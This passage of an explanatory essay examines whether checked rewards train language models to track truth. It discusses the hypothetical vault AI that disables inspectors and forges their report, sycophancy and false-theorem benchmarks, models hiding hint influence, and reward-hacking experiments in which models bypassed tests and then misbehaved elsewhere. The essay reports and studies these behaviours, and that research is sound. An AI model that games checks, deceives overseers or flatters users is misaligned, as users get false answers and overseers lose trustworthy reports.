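| An operator taught by AI-assisted science | Best inference in the original human net | Best inference in the best net that science can reach within the budget |
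| People using the most accurate net | Best inference in the net that science can reach | A simulator of those people, if their new net has no diamond in it |

Correct labels exclude only learners that err on the labelled cases, and the reward does not favour any of the remaining learners over the others. If 20 yes-or-no questions lie outside the training set, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways of answering them, all compatible with perfect answers in training. Most of these are silly. Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect the usual pressure towards simple solutions to remove it. A simulator is harder to dismiss because it also follows a simple rule.

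### A perfect record and a checker that cannot fail

A developer might do better than any of these proposals by sending an inspector into the vault after every training scene. The labels would then be correct even for tricks that humans can't understand. If training included enough of those tricks, every simulator in the table would lose reward.

A reporter that predicts what the inspector will write would not lose reward, because its answers match the translator's whenever the inspector's report is true. Christiano and colleagues worry that the SmartVault's AI could incapacitate the people sent to check on it and write their report itself. The translator's answer would then be that the diamond is gone, while the other reporter's answer would be that it is safe.

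A "perfect" checker can be one that made no mistakes in training or one that could not make any. Only the second kind can guarantee that a model tracking the checker's acceptance will always agree with a model tracking the truth. Proof-checking software comes close to this for formal statements. An answer key may have a perfect record, but it covers only the questions written into it.

### What else could break the tie

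Better labels don't remove every simulator, so Christiano and colleagues look for a property of the reporter's internal computation that training could penalise. Penalising complexity fails if the predictor's net is large enough, as in the world built on Conway's Game of Life. They find a penalty on computation more promising. To answer even one question, a simulator has to do much of the inference in the human net, whereas a translator can look up results the predictor has already computed.

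For this to work, training must include scenes that are hard for the simulator. Suppose an operator writes a message, encrypts it, and later asks what it said. An observer who saw only the encrypted text would need an impractical amount of computation to recover the message, so a simulator would fail. But the predictor would probably fail too, leaving the translator no conclusion to look up. The useful scenes are hard to work out with human concepts, but the predictor must work them out to forecast the footage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might construct such a set, and they considered this counterexample much more promising than the earlier ones.

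Another approach uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. A translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator needs the forecast of the rip to work out what a person would believe, so a penalty on using the predictor's later computations would favour the translator. The breaker replies with a robber who hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The hack settles that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" at that point, so the penalty favours that answer even if the diamond is then stolen.

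In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's contest for further ideas drew 197 proposals. One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put up the fake screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The translator's answer stays "stolen" throughout, while the simulator's switches abruptly to "safe" on the tenth. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so a translator's answers would also jump.

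These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor thinks, and they rejected any proposal with one plausible failure. Christiano still put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. In a real model, training might produce the translator because it is easier to learn, but correct labels don't guarantee this.

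### Making every answer come out true

A developer might try to exclude simulators by requiring every answer to be an honest translation of something in the predictor. This requirement may be weaker than it looks, because in logic a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns each word something to refer to. A reporter could meet the requirement by finding an interpretation of "diamond" and "room" that makes all the labelled answers true, even if "diamond" then refers to the predictor's representation of something else.

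Suppose the predictor has 1,000 internal variables that each switch on or off at random, and people have labelled five scenes. About 31 of the variables will match all five labels by chance. With 20 labelled scenes, the chance that any variable matches every label is less than one in a thousand. But a reporter could choose a set of variables and answer "yes" whenever an odd number of them are on. Some set of this kind will almost certainly fit even 200 labels exactly.

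More labels and a preference for simple rules would remove most of these accidental matches. A match with a variable for what people will believe, if the predictor has one, would be harder to remove. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. A reporter with enough freedom might therefore work out what a person would say and then build an interpretation that makes it true. Its answers would be the same as the simulator's, yet each would count as a faithful translation.

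Reading the predictor's internal state directly doesn't automatically solve this. Christiano and colleagues point out that when human concepts are complicated functions of a network's internal state, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers hope to find. Researchers would need to choose between interpretations using more than whether the answers match the labels.

### Three meanings of "what the checker accepts"

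A common summary of the objection to checked rewards is that a model learns to aim at whatever the checker accepts. This can be a claim about the model's behaviour, its goals or its concepts. Suppose a model writes a program that hard-codes the answers to Lambert's three Fibonacci tests. The claim about behaviour is that training made such programs more likely. The claim about goals is that the model represents passing the tests as something to bring about, and would use other means, such as deleting the tests, if they worked better. The claim about concepts is that when the model calls its program "correct", the internal state behind the word means "passes the tests".

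Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) warns against inferring a system's goal from its behaviour. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. In one example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI system puts trash in a bin. The system's network is probably processing the trash and the bin when the button is pressed, so the update strengthens whatever led it to pick up the trash. If the system later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button.

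Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because it also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. With a perfect checker, correctness always goes along with acceptance, so Turner's argument gives equal reason to expect a model that pursues correct answers and one that pursues acceptance.

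Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO. He also says he had not analysed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large gap for checked rewards, because such a model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards. If some of its reasoning is about how to pass the checker, Turner's account implies that training will strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to reward.

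Others think reward often does become the goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum question, reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that a system could behave in the ways training favours whether it sought reward, had a collection of context-specific habits, or had an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently after release.

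Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the reward-seeking goal should be taken seriously because it is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The same reason supports other goals closely tied to what training selects. This makes a goal of satisfying the checker plausible, but it isn't evidence that any model has one. Most of the shortcuts described so far, such as listing the names of trains, don't require such a goal.

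### The frog and the fly

The claim about concepts raises a problem that philosophers often illustrate with a frog. A frog snaps at a passing fly because a state in its nervous system responds to flies. The same state responds to any small, dark, moving thing, including an air-gun pellet, so the state could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food.

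Some philosophers try to settle such cases with teleological theories of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make content depend on functions, and their supporters usually take a thing's function to be what selection favoured it for. A state can then misrepresent, just as a heart can fail to pump blood even though that is its function. Some versions also count selection by learning, so training on a checked reward could in principle give meaning to a model's internal states.

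The frog's history does not obviously decide between the candidate meanings. If its ancestors lived where almost every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things were equally good habits. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty for a type of neuron that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. It says that a theory has the *indeterminacy problem* if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. A perfect checker creates this problem for "correct" and "accepted", since the two words apply to the same answers in training. A faulty checker is more like a pond where pellets are as nourishing as flies. Selection there would favour snapping at both, which counts against the meaning "fly".

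Several philosophers have applied these theories to language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* (2024) treats training as artificial selection that can give a model's internal states functions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of models trained with human feedback can be about things in the world, though they don't claim that such models understand language or have a conception of truth. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they hold that human feedback matters because it requires a model to align its outputs with the state of the world, and that predicting text alone probably isn't enough.

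*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the difference between learning to predict text and fine-tuning in causal terms. When a model learns to predict text, the updates depend on which words are probable, and probable words only tend to be appropriate. Fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate outputs because they are inappropriate. This is plausible when raters are right. But when a rater wrongly believes that the bridge opened in 1913, human feedback penalises the answer 1911 because the rater thinks it is wrong. The same reasoning would then give the model the function of matching raters' beliefs.

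A perfect checker is a better candidate for giving a model a function that concerns the facts, because answers lose reward only when they are wrong. But the reward still depends directly on the checker's verdict, so the model's function could be either to be correct or to get a favourable verdict. Circularity is also a problem. A theory meant to explain where meaning first comes from can't rely on functions that depend on someone's existing thoughts, and people's thoughts go into every rating and answer key.

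Bergman's *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) explores accepting some indeterminacy. On that view, there might be no fact about whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Likewise, if there is no fact about whether a model's word "correct" means correct or accepted, it would be a mistake to insist that it means "accepted".

### What the objection has to assume

The objection to checked rewards defines learners by how their answers vary, so it depends only on the claim about behaviour. A model can therefore be an acceptance-tracker without wanting anything or representing the checker. It qualifies if it habitually writes programs that return the three tested values.

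The claim that a model learns "whatever the checker accepts" is too strong, even as a claim about behaviour, because training strengthens only the accepted answers the model actually gives. Zhang's coding models, for example, kept making errors that the tests accepted but did not learn to make them more often.

With a perfect checker, the claim about behaviour is no cause for concern on the checked questions, because every accepted answer is right. The claim about goals would still matter, because a model that pursued acceptance might give correct answers while that was the easiest way to earn it, then falsify the checker's result once it could. Predicting this requires evidence that such a goal has formed, such as a model that keeps choosing reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. A rising reward or a hard-coded Fibonacci function doesn't provide that evidence.

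The claim about concepts affects how to describe a false answer. If "correct" means "accepted" to a model, and it calls a faulty program correct because the tests pass, its statement is true in its own terms, but the user still gets a program that doesn't work.

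## Whether truth-tracking carries over to questions that cannot be checked

The last premise of the argument for checked rewards is that whatever wins on the checked questions also governs the model's answers to unchecked ones. But developers train most chatbots on unchecked questions too, using human ratings to reward conversation alongside checked rewards for mathematics and code. The human ratings favour the human-belief simulator wherever the raters are wrong.

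### Two kinds of reward in one model

In the invented example of 1,000 training questions, the raters hold false beliefs about 50. Suppose a checker scores a share $w$ of those 50 and the raters score the rest. The truth-tracker then averages $0.95 + 0.05w$ and the simulator averages $1 - 0.05w$, so the truth-tracker scores higher only when $w$ exceeds one half.

A third policy beats both by giving the true answer where a checker does the scoring and the raters' answer where raters do. This conditional policy earns full reward whatever $w$ is. The last column of the table shows how a total training strength of 100 changes its odds against the tracker.

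| Share of disputed questions checked | Tracker | Simulator | Conditional policy | Its odds against the tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | multiplied by about 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.00 | multiplied by about 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | multiplied by about 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | no change |

Checking more of the disputed questions shrinks the conditional policy's lead over the tracker, but the lead reaches zero only when the checker covers all of them. A developer can also badly overestimate $w$, because it counts only disputed questions and school arithmetic contains very few. A model could spend half its training on checked problems while nearly all its disputed questions come from rated conversations.

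### What would make the split easy to learn

The conditional policy is less contrived than it sounds, because a model can follow it without any information about checkers. The model needs only a habit of working things out when the answer must be a number in a box, and a habit of agreeing in conversation. The two kinds of prompt look so different that a model would rarely apply the wrong habit.

Whether the habits stay separate depends on the coupling between the two kinds of question, meaning how much an update on one changes the answers to the other. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a coupling close to 1 between faulty and working programs. If mathematics problems and conversation were coupled that strongly, the split would be hard to learn, and the one-half rule would determine whether training favoured the tracker or the simulator. It would favour the tracker only if $w$ were large. With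 a small $w$, the habit of pleasing raters would spread to the checked questions too. If the coupling were close to zero, checked training would leave conversation as it was, and the split would appear by default. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the coupling between mathematics and conversation.

Starting odds also matter. If a model starts out a thousand times more likely to behave as a tracker than as a conditional policy, the two become equally likely at a training strength of about 690 when the checker covers 80% of the disputed questions, and about 170 when it covers 20%.

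A developer could try to remove the cue by putting checkable questions into ordinary conversations, including ones where the user states a false belief. Suppose the model cannot tell which disputed questions a checker will score, and the chance is 10%. A true answer earns 0.1 on average and a pleasing one earns 0.9. Training would favour the truth only if a checked answer were worth more than nine times as much as a rated one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this extra weight, so the developer would have to leave that step out. For truth-tracking to carry over to questions that no checker can score, the model would still have to treat them like the checkable questions they resemble.

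### What human ratings reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) documented approval-seeking before the term RLVR existed, in five assistants whose developers had used human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In 15,000 human comparisons of answers, analysed using 23 features, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

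Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this kind of training makes things worse. They start from a user who has stated a false belief, and from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which a higher reward multiplies an answer's original probability by more. Let $p_1$ be the original probability of agreeing with the user and $p_0$ the probability of correcting them. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average multipliers for the two kinds of answer. The probability of agreeing then changes by

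$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0}$$

If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the multipliers are 1.5 for agreeing and 1 for not agreeing, agreement rises to about 39%. For a model that agrees only 2% of the time, it rises to about 3%. Checked training could therefore help indirectly if it made a model so sure of the facts that it rarely agreed with a false belief, because later training on human ratings would then have little to amplify. This requires the checked stage to come first, and in some published recipes it comes last.

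Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each factual question in which a user had stated a mistaken belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. They scored the correcting answers higher on the rest, where picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more truthful. Rewards based on human ratings therefore don't always favour agreement over truth, even when users are wrong.

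Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief. To apply it, a developer has to know that the belief is false, and that knowledge is missing when the question has no checker.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators, but no better at the tasks themselves, which were answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. Other researchers later inspected the code and disputed that the setup was ordinary. In the story task, the training software had cut each story so short that the model usually could not have found the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

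The critics repeated one story experiment, but gave both models the full text, used a newer language model, and added an instruction to reason first. Reward and accuracy then rose together. The critics did not rerun any other experiment, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also note that the training reward in the programming task came from the two easiest tests for each problem. That half of the evidence is therefore more about a lenient checker than about human ratings.

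Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit, because raters who lack the evidence are the ones whose beliefs diverge from the facts. But the model could not see the story either, so it could not track what happened in it, and training had no truth-tracking policy to select.

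### False theorems and hinted answers

Many recent models have been trained heavily on mathematics with checked answers, so the benefits of such training should appear there first. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested whether ten models would "prove" false statements. They used a language model to turn 504 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible falsehoods, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. One problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is false. An answer counts as sycophantic if it misses the flaw and argues for the false statement.

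| Model | All problems | Proof problems it could solve | Proof problems it could not solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The last two columns depend on whether the model could solve the original, true version. Much of the failure comes from inability, since most models accept false statements more often on problems they cannot solve. But GPT-5 argued for a falsehood on about a fifth of the problems it could solve.

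The models were probably not trying to please anyone. When Petrov and colleagues made it appear that the model itself had proposed the false theorem, the rates rose by up to 15.6 points. The models seem to treat the statement they have to prove as true, whoever wrote it. An instruction to check the problem first lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by about 34 points, mostly because the model solved the correct problem without pointing out the error.

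The benchmark also gives some evidence on whether truth-tracking carries over from problems with a single final answer, which can be checked against an answer key, to proofs in ordinary language, which cannot. After matching the two groups for difficulty, Petrov and colleagues found that most models were more sycophantic on the proofs, by as much as 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. Weak transfer would produce this pattern, but Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models showed the reverse, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the formats.

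Outside mathematics, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve open models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Each question appeared once on its own and once with a hint towards a wrong answer. In the sycophancy version, a Stanford professor supposedly favoured that answer, and the models switched to it in about a third of runs (2,034 of 5,976).

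Young then asked whether the models acknowledged the professor's influence in their written reasoning. One automated judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of these cases, while a second method, which searched for keywords before consulting other models, found one in 97.3%. This gap makes it hard to say how often the models concealed the influence in their reasoning. Across all types of hint, the models mentioned the hint in roughly 29% of final answers, compared with 88% of their reasoning. But the prompt asked only for one option, so they had little reason to explain their choice in the final answer.

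Another hint claimed that an automatic grader expected the wrong answer. It changed 2,829 answers and the professor hint changed 2,034, although Young ranks the professor hint higher. If the counts are right, these models changed their answers more often when told what a checker accepts than when told what an expert believes, as we would expect of models that track acceptance.

Neither benchmark shows what the models would have done without checked training. Young cites two findings that come closer to showing this. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models disclosed such influences substantially more often than comparable models without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off.

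### Before and after the checked stage

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure sycophancy before and after RLVR. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. For both models, RLVR is the last stage and follows direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table gives the scores before and after RLVR. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

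| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons and fell slightly in the sixth. Most of the changes were small, and the largest was on opinions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no answer key. There is no evidence here that the checked stage made either model less likely to agree with people.

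Yang and colleagues also question whether human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. If ratings are not the main source, a simulator's head start may come largely from human text and developers' own examples.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, disagree with Yang and colleagues about the same OLMo model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object. The model gave up its right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests, since Yang and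 colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and up to four escalating objections.

In both studies, RLVR did not undo the effects of earlier training. Blank and colleagues also show that a model can readily learn to give in to objections from training data that contains almost no examples of it. Half of their DPO data paired a preferred answer from a large Qwen model with a rejected answer from a tiny one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, but almost none of the training examples included an objection from a user. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut the rate to 0.6%. So a disposition can spread from one kind of question to another during late training, as the sixth premise requires, although this one was unwanted.

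No clean comparison of checked and human-rated rewards appears to exist. It would train two copies of one model, one only on checked rewards and the other only on human ratings, and then test both on questions that neither reward had covered. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes after preference training has already shaped the model. The RLVR label also doesn't guarantee that a checker set every reward in that stage. *Tulu 3* is the better documented case, and its scores barely moved.

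The before-and-after evidence on invented answers is clearer, and it is unfavourable. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

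This resembles the false theorems. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for noticing that a question is defective and loses no reward by assuming that it is sound. Checked rewards on a narrow set of questions can therefore teach a model something false about other questions, even if every verdict is correct. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, can suffer similarly, as it did when Chandak and colleagues rewarded a forecasting model only for right answers.

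### Training on tasks that have no checker

Some researchers build a reward for the uncheckable task itself instead of relying on checked training to carry over. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, work on "fuzzy" tasks, which nobody can verify easily or objectively. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. They assumed that an expert could judge the work well, but only for a small number of samples, and used a much stronger language model as the expert.

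In Ye and Benton's experiments, a weaker model, the proxy, supplied the training reward. When the proxy was left unchanged, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the proxy's reward kept rising. On stories, training this way achieved only 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, and on research plans it achieved only 39%.

They improved on this by regularly collecting the expert's written comments on the model's latest work and fine-tuning the proxy on them. On stories, this recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer. On research plans, it recovered all of the gain with 10 times fewer. Proxies that learned only from the expert's numerical scores failed sooner.

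The results are encouraging about skill, but a model that simulated the expert would also get the full score. Ye and Benton also do not test whether training a model on checked tasks first makes it more truthful on fuzzy ones.

### When cheating spreads

The most direct evidence that checked training can change behaviour elsewhere comes from models that learned to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests they could bypass. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because narrow training produces broad bad behaviour.

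The training environments came from real production, but MacDiarmid and colleagues told the models about the cheats, either in the prompt or beforehand through invented documents.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work in 2026 with open models from the OLMo and GPT-OSS families. Their programming environment allowed three cheats, such as making every comparison return "equal" or ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran. A solution earned the main reward if the tests passed. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from invented documents, the two OLMo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

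The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. The worst OLMo 7B run misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. OLMo 32B clearly misbehaved more than it did after the same training with the cheats disabled. The increase was less clear for OLMo 7B, because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour. With both the prompt and the documents, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, ended up misbehaving less than before.

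Some of the effect may not come from the reward. Exposure to the invented documents raised misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise. Golechha and colleagues also removed two of the original tests and rewrote the grading for the rest, because it had counted gibberish and confusion as malice. Among other limits, they note that their study covered only a small number of cheats and no models above roughly 120 billion parameters.

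In several runs with a KL penalty, the model worked on the problem honestly in its written reasoning but then cheated in its answer. These runs showed less misbehaviour on other tests, but there are too few runs to say that the penalty caused either result.

The cheating experiments give mixed evidence for the sixth premise. They show that rewards on programming tasks can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, so training does not inevitably produce a model that keeps its behaviour on checked tasks entirely separate from its behaviour elsewhere. But the habit that spread was exploiting the checker, and no comparable experiment has shown an honest habit spreading the same way.

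There is some reason to expect honest success to generalise less than cheating does. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If a model usually presents itself as helpful, cheating gives it a strong reason to revise that self-image. Passing a test by writing a working program fits the self-image it already has, so even thousands of such rewards might do little to change how it answers a mistaken user.
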